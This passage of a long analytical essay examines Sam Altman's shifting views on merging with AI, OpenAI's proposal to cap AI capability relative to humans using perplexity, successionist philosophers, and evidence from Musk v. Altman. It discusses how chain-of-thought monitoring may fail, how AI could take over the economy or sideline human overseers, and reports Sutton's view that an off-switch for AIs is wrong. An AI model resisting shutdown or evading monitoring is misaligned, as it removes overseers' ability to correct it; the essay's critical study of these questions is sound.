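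Altman also said it would be very bad if the industry treated the next four years as it had treated the last four. He called for more caution and for shared standards because he didn't know whether Anthropic's work was safe and thought Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. At a Semafor conference the same month, he said that fully autonomous AI development without human oversight was not currently safe, as Mint's *Heroes Have Flaws* reports.

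Altman's remarks at the DealBook Summit are hard to reconcile with the succession plan he described in February. If humans own OpenAI, sit on its board and can dismiss an AI chief executive, they have delegated a job and kept control. But OpenAI's rivals would have the same incentives to appoint one. If AI ran companies better than people did, any company with a human in charge would lose business, and directors who couldn't follow the AI's reasoning would have little basis for overruling it. After twenty years of such appointments, AI might run most of the economy without anyone having decided that it should. Altman can defend handing over one company, but unless he can explain what would stop the others from following, he is recommending the first step of the process he calls terrible.

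### "People must remain in control of the future"

OpenAI published an essay with this title on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, under the names of Altman, Brockman and the company. They wrote that if superintelligence would cost humanity control of its future, they would prefer not to build it at all, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out their two principles:

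1. There should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits can rise as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow.
2. A developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it moves past each successive threshold of capability.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing dangerous capabilities, already follows part of the second principle by requiring stronger safeguards for stronger systems. The new part is that every company would apply the same thresholds, so that a cautious developer didn't fall behind a reckless one. As an example of how caution can set a developer back, Altman and Brockman mentioned the pause in training and testing that OpenAI had begun in September without knowing what its rivals were doing.

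The first principle goes further because it would apply even if researchers completely solved alignment. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes Altman and Brockman's argument that a perfectly aligned AI might still be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". For example, such an AI might recommend rebuilding the world's financial system. People could decide whether to accept the plan if the AI explained it well enough for experts to check. But if the plan depended on reasoning that no human could follow in a lifetime, people could only trust it. They might be right to trust it, and they might live very well, but they would no longer be making the choice themselves.

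In his 2017 essay, Altman treated mutual care as enough to prevent a conflict. In November 2026 he also wanted people to understand enough to decide. He now saw the gap in ability, which a merge was supposed to make harmless, as a danger in itself.

Altman and Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, for the sake of science, medicine, business and defense against cyberattacks, and wrote that AI should maximize human empowerment. They saw this goal as a reason both to build AI and to limit it. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) adds that they thought laboratories alone shouldn't decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. When he announced the essay on X, Altman admitted that it was a high-level idea and that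 "the details will matter a lot".

### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

A limit on intelligence requires a way to measure it. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, together with other tests, and called it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had made the case for it eight days earlier, in a post Altman called the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

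A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave, on average, to the tokens that really came next. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th correct token, the definition in gentic.news' *Perplexity* is

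perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ ).

If a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a lower perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

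The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) explains that Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on code from its own systems, which the company had kept out of the training data. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives his account of what models could do at each level. The last two columns of the table follow from the scores if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard.

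| Level of capability | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5: fluent conversation | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% |
| Answers to long-open mathematical questions | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Further, unknown capabilities expected | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

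Pachocki argued that new abilities mostly come from better prediction, and that nobody knew in advance which would appear at which score. A developer can't test for an ability it hasn't thought of, but it can watch the score fall. He proposed that companies agree on a score they won't pass until they reach some concrete milestone in monitoring. One example he gave was a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. Brockman had explained at the DealBook Summit that this practice may stop working because more advanced models can do more of their computation without writing it down. Pachocki also warned that AI might help produce a rapid series of basic advances in training as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring methods could improve.

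The proposal has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki listed himself, according to Mint's *Explained*. Companies use different training and test data, so their scores aren't comparable, as Microsoft's head of AI also pointed out. The steps in the table are small. Only 0.06 separates the model that began solving open mathematical problems from the top of the range where OpenAI expects the next surprises, and a different choice of test data could easily move a score by more than that. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some of any text is unpredictable. Near that floor, ever smaller improvements in the score would mean ever larger gains in intelligence, so the measure would need to be most precise there.

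The most damaging weakness is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. A company could stop at the agreed score and keep making its system more capable by teaching it to reason for longer. This is presumably why Altman and Brockman wanted other tests as well, but the more the limit depends on those tests, the less it depends on perplexity.

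Google DeepMind researchers separately objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The objection is fair with regard to factual accuracy, but it matters less here because the limit is meant to track general ability. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a more practical complaint from Reuters, that Pachocki hadn't specified the milestone or said who would verify it.

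Perplexity also can't be used to set a limit "relative to people", because it compares one model with another on the same text. A person's intelligence has little to do with how well they guess the next token of OpenAI's code, and if people became wiser or better educated, no model's score would change. The measure might help developers agree on a first pause, which Altman and Brockman wanted to base on whether people can still monitor the models, but it doesn't help them decide how far ahead of humanity AI should be.

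### "As human capabilities grow"

Altman repeated this condition in his post on X, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full. He wrote that the limits can increase "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow". Neither he nor OpenAI defined human capabilities, and when the limits can increase depends greatly on whether the term includes what people can do with the help of AI.

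Suppose a skilled person scores 100 on some scale and society lets AI reach twice the human score, so the limit is 200. If help from AI counts, a person with a good assistant may score 130, which raises the limit to 260. An assistant at that level may lift the person to 170, and the limit becomes 340. AI would raise its own limit each round, even though no one had become more confident that it was safe.

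If only unaided ability counts, the human score stays close to 100 for a long time. Better schooling might raise it a little, but raising it a lot would require changing people's brains, through genetic enhancement or the sort of interface that Merge Labs wants to build. A strong merge would then be one of the few ways to loosen the limit. OpenAI would benefit from a looser limit and already owns part of Merge Labs.

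If the purpose of the limit is to ensure that people understand AI well enough to control it, a third answer is that tools should count when they improve oversight. An assistant does this when it explains another system's plan in terms an expert can check. But the expert has to trust the explanation, and if the assistant is also too complicated to understand, the expert has the same problem with the assistant. By this standard, a brain interface would count for little if it carried more data to a person who couldn't judge it any faster.

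### Three ways to read the record

The simplest interpretation of these nine years is that Altman changed his mind. In 2017 he thought a merge was probably the best humans could hope for, and in 2026 he wanted AI to stay within reach of human understanding. He admitted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", and added, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

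His earlier statements make the move look smaller. He had wanted regulation in 2015 and worldwide coordination in 2017, and OpenAI had proposed a limit on the growth of capability in 2023. He told Vanity Fair in October 2026 that his statements had been "unbelievably consistent over the last decade", as TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a 'Bully'* reports. He has a reasonable case on the subject he was discussing, the need for AI companies to work with one another and with governments. But the 2023 and 2026 limits differ in kind. If capability may grow by 20% a year, it could be about six times as high after ten years and keep rising indefinitely. The 2026 limit is relative to people, so it can hold AI where it is for as long as people and safety methods don't improve. This difference and the claim that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond control amount to a real change of view,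 though a much narrower one than giving up the merge.

The merge may instead have survived under another name. "The Gentle Singularity", the work "in tandem", the prediction that society and AI will evolve together and the condition about growing human capabilities all describe people and machines developing side by side. A weak merge is little more than that. The two principles don't forbid a strong merge either, and an interface that made people more capable would fit the proposal very well.

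It is easy to read too much into such phrases. Nearly every technology company promises to make its customers more capable, and OpenAI wrote in 2015, before Altman had published anything called "The Merge", that AI should extend human wills. Altman had co-founded a company to build brain interfaces, so he could have mentioned them if he had meant the condition about human capabilities to refer to them. The money he directed to Merge Labs is far stronger evidence than the wording of the November essay. He once said he would love uploading, but he didn't mention it in any of these later statements. He may have lost interest in it or learned that it alarms people.

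The least flattering interpretation is that Altman tells each audience what it wants to hear. He told a business magazine that an AI should have his job, told Axios's readers that being human won't change, complained to an audience of founders about trading liberty for safety, and asked diplomats for common standards. In June he called for a body that could slow AI down, and in August he sounded impatient with people who worry too much. Past accusations lend this interpretation some support. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes The New Yorker's account of a call after Altman's dismissal in 2023, in which the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception. According to people on the call, he said, "I can't change my personality." Altman told The New Yorker that he didn't recall saying it.

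He also had good reasons to sound cautious in November. California's attorney general had sued OpenAI two days before the DealBook interview, alleging that it had failed to contain experimental AI systems, which OpenAI disputes. A company also gives up little by calling for shared limits if it suspects its rivals won't agree to them, and no other developer had accepted Pachocki's proposal when he made it.

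But someone who only wanted to please wouldn't have told Politico, whose readers include the officials who might regulate him, that the world should accept some harm from AI. Nor would he have published internal scores that help OpenAI's competitors. Some of the apparent contradictions also aren't real, because a person can accept some accidents and frauds in exchange for a useful technology and still refuse any risk of losing control of it. From September onwards he warned the public, the Security Council and the DealBook audience that humans could lose control to AI. His choice of audience seems to explain which half of his view he stressed, and what he left out at the developer conference, better than it explains the view itself.

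On balance, the record best fits the view that Altman still wants people and AI to grow together, took the strong merge seriously enough to start a company for it, and has become more worried that people will be left behind. The main evidence against this is the February interview, in which he offered his own job to an AI without hesitating. Someone with that worry ought to have hesitated, and he has not explained why he didn't.

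## How a merge differs from replacing humanity

In November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather not build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. Successionists think people should be willing to hand over the future if AI would make better use of it. A merge lies somewhere between these positions. How close it comes to successionism depends mostly on what happens to the people alive when it begins.

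### Successionism in its holders' own words

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast a world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" had replaced it. He didn't regard this as oblivion, because people pass on culture as well as genes. Culture has always depended on human bodies, but once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves, it could keep developing without people.

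Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, also estimated when this might happen. The retina sends the brain about a million results ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each one, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. He guessed that the whole brain does 10,000 times as much work as the retina, or about a million times as much as a desktop computer of the day. The cost of computing was falling a thousandfold every twenty years, or a millionfold every forty, so he expected personal computers to match the brain in about forty years, which would be the late 2020s.

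Moravec, however, didn't want to spend a long life listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk, so he proposed moving human minds into computers. This is the kind of merge that Altman later said he would love. One of the classic successionist texts therefore contains a strong merge, which gives critics some reason to suspect that the idea of merging with machines goes together with the idea of being replaced by them.

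Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a winner of the Turing Award, his field's highest honor, set out his argument for succession in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity and can decide how the world is run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
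4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans". Altman's merge would fit the second possibility. But in a remark that Turing Post quotes, Sutton put enhanced humans first and AIs after them, which would make a merge a step toward replacement.

The argument shows at most that succession will happen, and its claim about the lack of a world authority is too weak to support that conclusion. Countries can agree to limit one danger without agreeing on how to run the world, as they did when they phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

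Sutton welcomes succession for separate reasons. He sees four great stages in the universe: dust, stars, life and now designed beings. Plants and animals make copies of themselves without understanding how they work, whereas he expects people to understand the intelligence they design. In his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends meeting this change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also considers it wrong to keep powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which quotes a Wall Street Journal essay, reports that he compares AIs to children and says no parent would want a button that switched off a child who misbehaved. Asked whether he could accept AIs wiping out humanity, he said it would be OK if people really were holding the universe back.

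Patel accepted all four steps, but he was not reassured, as Sutton is, by our kinship with AI. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of them. He suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton doubted that universal values exist, but he agreed that change should be voluntary. It is hard to see how he could guarantee this if no one can decide how the world is run, because no one could then protect the people who refuse.

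Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research company Emerj, defines a "worthy successor" to humanity as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value", according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that he told a symposium in New York that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity is only a torch carrying the flame. He thought it would be silly to insist on preserving the species as it is if AI could carry the flame further.

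The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from capability, but nobody thinks a navigation system matters more than a human because it finds better routes. The torch image requires conscious successors, and a test of capability can't establish that they are conscious. An AI could outperform humanity at everything and spread through the galaxy without having any experiences, and by Faggella's own reasoning it would then have put out the flame.

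The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further, arguing in a passage quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* that people should engineer their own extinction if the planet's resources could support artificial creatures with better lives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the resources one person uses could support a being with 80 units of well-being instead of 50. The exchange raises the total by 30, but the person loses all 50 units, and the new being would have missed nothing if no one had created it. Someone who cares only about the total should accept the exchange, though most parents would refuse to swap their child for a happier one.

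### Changing people instead of replacing them

Transhumanists such as Bostrom also look forward to beings far more capable than humans, but they hope that people alive today can become them. In the usual version, adults decide for themselves whether to enhance their bodies and minds. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks that reaching humanity's full potential would probably involve "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". The hope, according to the magazine, is that posthuman successors would preserve what is best about people.

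*Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* accuses transhumanists of playing with words. Bostrom wants to prevent human extinction no matter what it takes, but he and his allies count posthuman descendants as part of humanity, so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without this counting as "human extinction." The complaint is fair in public debate, since people who hear a warning about human extinction will think of their own species. But the broader definition isn't absurd. If a couple's great-grandchildren had engineered bodies and lived for 300 years, most people would still say the family had survived.

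### Altman's answers to four questions

The table compares these views on whether existing people survive, whether they consent, whether the future's value depends on a link to humans, and whether human extinction is acceptable if the successors are good enough.

| View | Existing people survive? | They consent? | Value depends on a link to humans? | Extinction acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
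| Moravec | Some might, as uploads | Not discussed for society as a whole | Partly: machines inherit human culture | Yes |
| Sutton | Not necessarily | He wants change to be voluntary | No | Yes, if humans hold the universe back |
| Faggella | Not required | Not part of his definition | No | Yes, for a worthy successor |
| Transhumanists who stress choice | Yes | Yes | Usually | Only if people become the successors |
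| Altman | He hopes to, by uploading | Silent in 2017, optional in 2025 | Mostly yes | Silent in 2017, apparently no in 2026 |

In "The Merge", Altman doesn't promise that anyone now alive will survive. He writes about species and about designing "our own descendants", but having descendants doesn't keep people alive. Only his remarks elsewhere about uploading show that he hopes to be part of that future himself. The essay also doesn't mention people who would rather not merge. He later described plugging in as a choice, but he named nothing that would protect those who decline.

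The evidence on the link to humans is mixed. A team whose members care about one another has human members, at least at first. But in 2016 Altman told The New Yorker, as quoted by Truthdig, that "our descendants will either conquer the galaxy or extinguish consciousness in the universe forever". This sounds a lot like Faggella's view, because by that standard a galaxy full of conscious machines and no people would count as a success. However, Altman offered it as a reason to "level up humans".

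In 2017, Altman preferred a merge to humanity fading away, but he didn't say whether fading away would be acceptable if digital intelligence flourished afterwards. Sutton thinks it would be. Altman seems to disagree, judging by his 2015 statement that humans should fight such an outcome and by what he wrote in 2026. In May 2026 he also posted that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, dismisses this as an attempt to calm people worried about layoffs. The post may well have been about jobs, so it is only weak evidence of Altman's views on extinction.

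Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, also cites Altman's joke that he is a "stochastic parrot", a phrase that critics use for language models, and his remark that it takes a lot of energy to train a human. Torres infers that Altman sees people and AI as one family, so that AI replacing humanity would be like one generation replacing another. That doesn't follow, because two humans are far more alike than a human and a chatbot, and nobody concludes that it would be fine to replace one human with another. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that Altman once told Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement for faster AI development, "you cannot outaccelerate me", but he was boasting about speed, so this remark doesn't mean much either.

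### The charge of pro-extinctionism

Truthdig calls Altman a pro-extinctionist, which it defines as someone who claims that humanity should go extinct by giving way to some form of posthuman. Torres makes nearly the same case. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The merge that Altman calls the best case is uploading.
2. Uploaded people would not be *Homo sapiens*.
3. After the merge, no *Homo sapiens* would remain.
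4. Altman's best case is therefore the extinction of humanity.

The essay's examples, electrodes and friendship with a chatbot, don't support the claim that a merge means uploading, and Altman's phrase "full-on-crazy version" implies that there are milder versions. Torres points out that electrodes already ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and distinguishes technologies that enhance people from those that turn them into something else. By that distinction, electrodes can evidently be acceptable. The critics have a stronger case when they argue that Altman personally wants to be uploaded.

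Biological classification can't settle whether a person has survived being uploaded. Uploads arguably wouldn't be *Homo sapiens*, since a species consists of living organisms and a program isn't one, but this would be equally true of an upload that remembered its childhood and loved its children.

*Homo sapiens* would disappear only if everyone uploaded their minds or if the people who stayed biological died out. Altman has predicted neither, and Truthdig can attribute such a prediction to him only by misapplying his 2016 remark about enslavement.

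Even if everyone uploaded, the word "extinction" would cover two very different events. An asteroid could kill every human being, or every human being could turn into something that biologists would classify differently, without anyone having to die. Truthdig compares Altman to a surgeon who offers a painful operation as the only way to ensure the patient dies young, but this comparison works only if uploading kills the person.

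### Would an uploaded person survive?

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known treatment of this problem in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined a machine that scans a traveler's body on Earth, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica remembers the traveler's life and continues with their plans. People would disagree about whether the traveler survives.

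Parfit then imagined that the scanner left the original alive. The person on Earth and the replica on Mars are two people, so they can't both be the one traveler who stepped into the machine. Yet the replica is exactly as it would have been if the scanner had destroyed the original. Parfit concluded that people should care about whether someone in the future has the right psychological connections to them, such as memories, intentions and character, rather than about identity. He thought that any reliable cause of these connections would do, including a machine.

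If Parfit is right, a species could end without anyone losing what matters in survival, but something else could still be lost. When all the speakers of a language gradually switch to another, nobody dies, but the language and much of what people expressed in it are gone. The end of birth, aging and bodily life might be a far greater loss of this kind, though still very different from the death of eight billion people.

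One serious objection, from philosophers who think a person is a living animal, is that destroying the animal kills the person, whatever the replica remembers. Another is that a computer may not be able to be conscious. If it can't, the upload would experience nothing, and the merge that Altman said he would love would kill everyone who chose it. Outsiders might still believe the machines' claims to be those people.

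Parfit's view is also less reassuring the more an upload changes. Moravec expected uploaded minds to exchange memories and skills until each mostly remembered other people's experiences. Ordinary people forget most of their childhood too, but they don't replace those memories with someone else's. Suppose an upload trades a random tenth of its memories every year. After ten years it has 35% of its original memories, and after fifty years about 0.5%. Each year's mind closely resembles the one before, which Parfit called continuity, but the direct connections to the original person, which he thought mattered more, have almost disappeared.

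### People who refuse or can't join

Uploading doesn't help people who never upload, even if everyone who does survives the process. If 95% of eight billion people uploaded, 400 million would still be biological. If those 400 million lost their land or livelihoods and died out, that would be extinction in the ordinary sense, however well the uploaded people were doing. This is the critics' best argument, and it doesn't depend on any theory of personal identity.

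Torres asks who would own the computers that uploaded minds run on, and expects the rich to keep everyone else out. New technology often becomes cheap. If computing costs kept falling a thousandfold every twenty years, as Moravec described, an upload that cost $10 million would cost $10,000 twenty years later. But Moravec also imagined uploads thinking a thousand times faster than people, so by the time ordinary families could afford to join, the first uploads would have had the equivalent of 20,000 years to arrange the world to suit themselves. Even those who got in might not be safe, because their existence would depend on the owner of the hardware.

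Refusal may not be a free choice either. Torres quotes Kurzweil's warning that anyone who doesn't upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". If employers hired only merged workers, a person could formally consent to merging without having a real alternative. Altman told The New Yorker in 2026 that his idea of winning was for the "insane sci-fi future" to come true "for all of us". That counts against the accusation that he wants to leave most people out, but it is only a hope, and he didn't say how it would be achieved.

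### Four cases

Moravec described how a robot surgeon might replace a brain gradually. The surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to switch that layer's work from the tissue to the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the tissue and moves a fraction of a millimeter deeper. Eventually the skull is empty and the patient's mind runs on a computer. It seems natural to say that the patient has survived and fully consented.

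The button is weaker evidence than Moravec suggests, because if the program sends exactly the same signals as the tissue, the rest of the brain will produce the same words. The patient will report no difference even if part of their experience has gone. The slow procedure also ends in the same state as a quick scan that destroys the brain, so on Parfit's account the same things survive either way, though the slow procedure may feel safer.

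A society with a merged majority and a biological minority could avoid replacement if the minority kept its property, its laws and its right to have children. *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that some transhumanists call members of such a minority "legacy humans", and warns that posthumans might keep them as pets. Even well-meaning uploads might stop waiting for the minority's answers, because at Moravec's speeds a one-month public consultation would last 83 years for the majority. The minority would be safest if its rights didn't depend on taking part in every decision.

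In some merged systems, the human part would contribute nothing. Suppose a woman with a brain implant has to approve each of an AI's decisions, and after 10,000 decisions she has never changed one. The system would behave the same without her, so calling it a merge doesn't establish who is in charge. This needn't be bad for her, since a retired owner can live on a company's profits without contributing to it. But it matters whether the AI values her for her own sake. If it cares only about results, it has good reason to disconnect her, and by Shiller's argument it should use her share of the resources for something better.

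The last case is a world in which AI keeps humans comfortable but makes all the important decisions. Existing people and the species survive, and people may even have agreed to the arrangement. Altman rejected this outcome, whether described as a nature reserve or as the life of a Labrador. Sutton's comments to Patel contain a good objection to Altman's view, which is that most people already have no say over who controls nuclear weapons, and often little control over their governments, so they might hardly notice the change. But human rulers need soldiers, workers and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate, while an AI that needed none of them could ignore a strike indefinitely.

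Altman seems to care more about people's power to decide than about what their bodies are made of, which sets him apart from both his critics and Sutton. If everyone uploaded and remained in charge, biological humanity would end, which the critics would regard as a disaster and Altman might not. If people lived in comfort but without power, biological humanity would survive, but Altman considers that a terrible outcome. Critics on the side that *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* calls Team Human also oppose it, because they don't want posthumans to marginalize or replace people.

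### Why softer versions appeal

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit tries to explain why successionist ideas spread, whether or not they are true. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they also want to think of themselves as good. They may also find it sad that machines could make human work and achievement irrelevant. A story in which AI is humanity's child, or the next step in progress, eases both the conflict and the sadness. Kulveit expects milder stories about partnership between humans and AI to spread too, partly because chatbots repeat them. A chatbot that appeals to its users' sympathy holds their attention, and a story about partnership attracts more sympathy than one about replacement.

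A merge may be the most comforting version, because the people who build the AI get to merge with it. Altman's history fits this explanation fairly well. Within a year, he went from warning about superhuman AI to co-founding a company to build it, and two years later he was writing hopefully about a merge. But he could have found comfort in other beliefs. Kulveit also lists the belief that it is better for careful people to build AI first. And even if Altman does find the idea of a merge comforting, he could still be right about it.

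Kulveit also describes a common trick in debates about succession, in which someone defends the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treats this as support for whatever form happens by default. The word "merge" makes a similar trick easy, since an enthusiast can make uploading sound harmless by comparing it to using a phone. Torres does the reverse and treats students who let ChatGPT write their essays as taking a small step towards becoming cyborgs.

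Kulveit doesn't rule out that a wiser humanity might someday choose to hand over to AI. He objects to people making that choice now for everyone who comes later, when they understand little about consciousness and might not be able to reverse the decision. His concern about reversibility is a good reason to treat the forms of a merge differently. A user can delete a chatbot, and a surgeon may be able to remove an implant, but no one can return an uploaded mind to a brain that the scan destroyed.

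## Four explanations of OpenAI's conduct and what each predicts

People who have worked at OpenAI or studied it explain its conduct in four main ways. The first is that Altman's outlook, including his hope for a merge, drives its decisions. The second is that money and competition drive them. The third is that Altman promises whatever the moment requires, so OpenAI's commitments were never firm. The fourth is that OpenAI is doing what it claims to do, making AI safer by releasing it step by step. More than one of these can be true, since a company that sincerely believes in gradual release still needs money for computers.

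### Musk v. Altman

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he funded with about $38 million into a business that enriched its insiders. The trial opened in Oakland on 28 April 2026. The founders testified, and the lawyers produced private emails and Brockman's journal. On 18 May nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to CityNews' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026).

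Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026) explains that the jurors did not rule on the merits. The verdict therefore doesn't establish why OpenAI became a business or whether anyone lied about it. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, went well beyond the verdict when he told reporters that jurors had found the lawsuit to be an "after-the-fact contrivance". Musk's lawyers promised to appeal, although appeals against a jury's findings of fact rarely succeed.

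Geo News' *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that each side accused the other of caring more about money than about the public. Each had an obvious reason to make its own motives look good. Emails and notes from the time are better evidence than testimony because their writers weren't addressing a jury, but they are still imperfect, since Altman wrote many of his early emails to a billionaire whose money he wanted.

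### Altman's outlook

Suppose Altman is sure that superhuman AI will arrive whatever anyone does, and that merging with it is the good ending. Delaying AI would then only change who builds it and when. More people would also die before uploading works, and Altman expected to be uploaded himself. Research on how humans can control a separate, much smarter machine would seem to address a problem that the merge will remove. And if people merge with AI by using it every day, popular chatbots already advance the merge.

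Altman did hold the first of these beliefs in private. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces an email he sent to Musk on 25 May 2015, half a year before OpenAI opened. He had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and he wrote, "I think the answer is almost definitely not." He concluded that someone other than Google should build AI first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" rather than a merge. His belief that AI was inevitable was enough by itself to make him want to join the race.

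The founding announcement's phrase about AI as an extension of human wills is also poor evidence for the outlook. Musk put it into a draft on 8 December 2015, and Altman kept a shorter version about an hour later. In March 2016, a Wired fact-checker asked about OpenAI's strategy, and Brockman proposed answering that many agents with similar capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". He was describing a balance of power, in which people and their AI systems can remain separate.

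The outlook can also lead to the opposite conduct. The team in Altman's essay can't work without an aligned AI, so a sincere believer in the merge ought to spend heavily on alignment. Altman sounds more like this kind of believer in his early emails. In June 2015 he told Musk that safety "should be a first-class requirement", and in November he planned bylaws under which OpenAI would need its board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. If belief in the merge could lead Altman either to neglect alignment or to fund it generously, neither is strong evidence that the belief influences his conduct.

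Musk's own views are a further difficulty. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told the jury Neuralink's goal was AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis". Altman had much the same hope, yet Musk sued OpenAI partly for failing to put safety first, so their disagreement wasn't about the merge.

Musk also testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, once called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly favors his own species. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. If that is accurate, OpenAI began partly as a reaction against successionism. The account is Musk's memory of a private argument, but Altman's email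 about Google confirms that the founders saw Google as the company to beat.

No insider in this record cites the merge or transhumanism as a reason for a decision. Sutskever, Brockman, Mira Murati (OpenAI's former chief technology officer) and Helen Toner (a former director) testified, and others gave interviews to The New Yorker for its April 2026 investigation, which also drew on private notes. In the published accounts, these insiders talk about money, control, honesty and safety.

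This counts against the outlook explanation, though not heavily. A belief can shape someone's judgment without coming up in meetings, and Musk's lawyers could hardly attack Altman for wanting to merge with AI when their own client owned Neuralink. But Altman's former colleagues have accused him of many things. If he had regularly cited the merge as a reason for OpenAI's decisions, one of them would probably have mentioned it by now.

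### Money and competition

This explanation has much better documentary evidence. OpenAI was competing for staff before it opened. On the morning of the launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and he asked to raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. By the following February, Facebook had verbally offered one member of the group about $1.25 million a year. That September, Altman sent Musk the terms of a deal in which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing for $10 million.

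By 2017 the founders had realized that a nonprofit couldn't raise enough money for advanced AI, and they discussed a for-profit company. Musk wanted to run it. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Musk said he needed complete control only at the beginning but wouldn't commit to that in a contract, which made Altman "extremely uncomfortable". When the others asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk died, he suggested that control might pass to his children.

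Brockman and Sutskever distrusted both Musk and Altman. That September they emailed the two men, telling Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgment and asking whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk called this "the final straw" and told them to leave or carry on as a nonprofit, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Musk left the board in 2018. The dispute was at least as much about power as about money, since the founders agreed that OpenAI needed billions but disagreed about who would be in charge.

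Brockman's journal is the most embarrassing evidence. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he asked himself, "What will take me to $1B?" days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. In another private note, he wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a declared social purpose.) Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that the judge cited this note when she sent the case to trial in January 2026, and that Musk's lawyer said her ruling confirmed there was "substantial evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had knowingly given false assurances.

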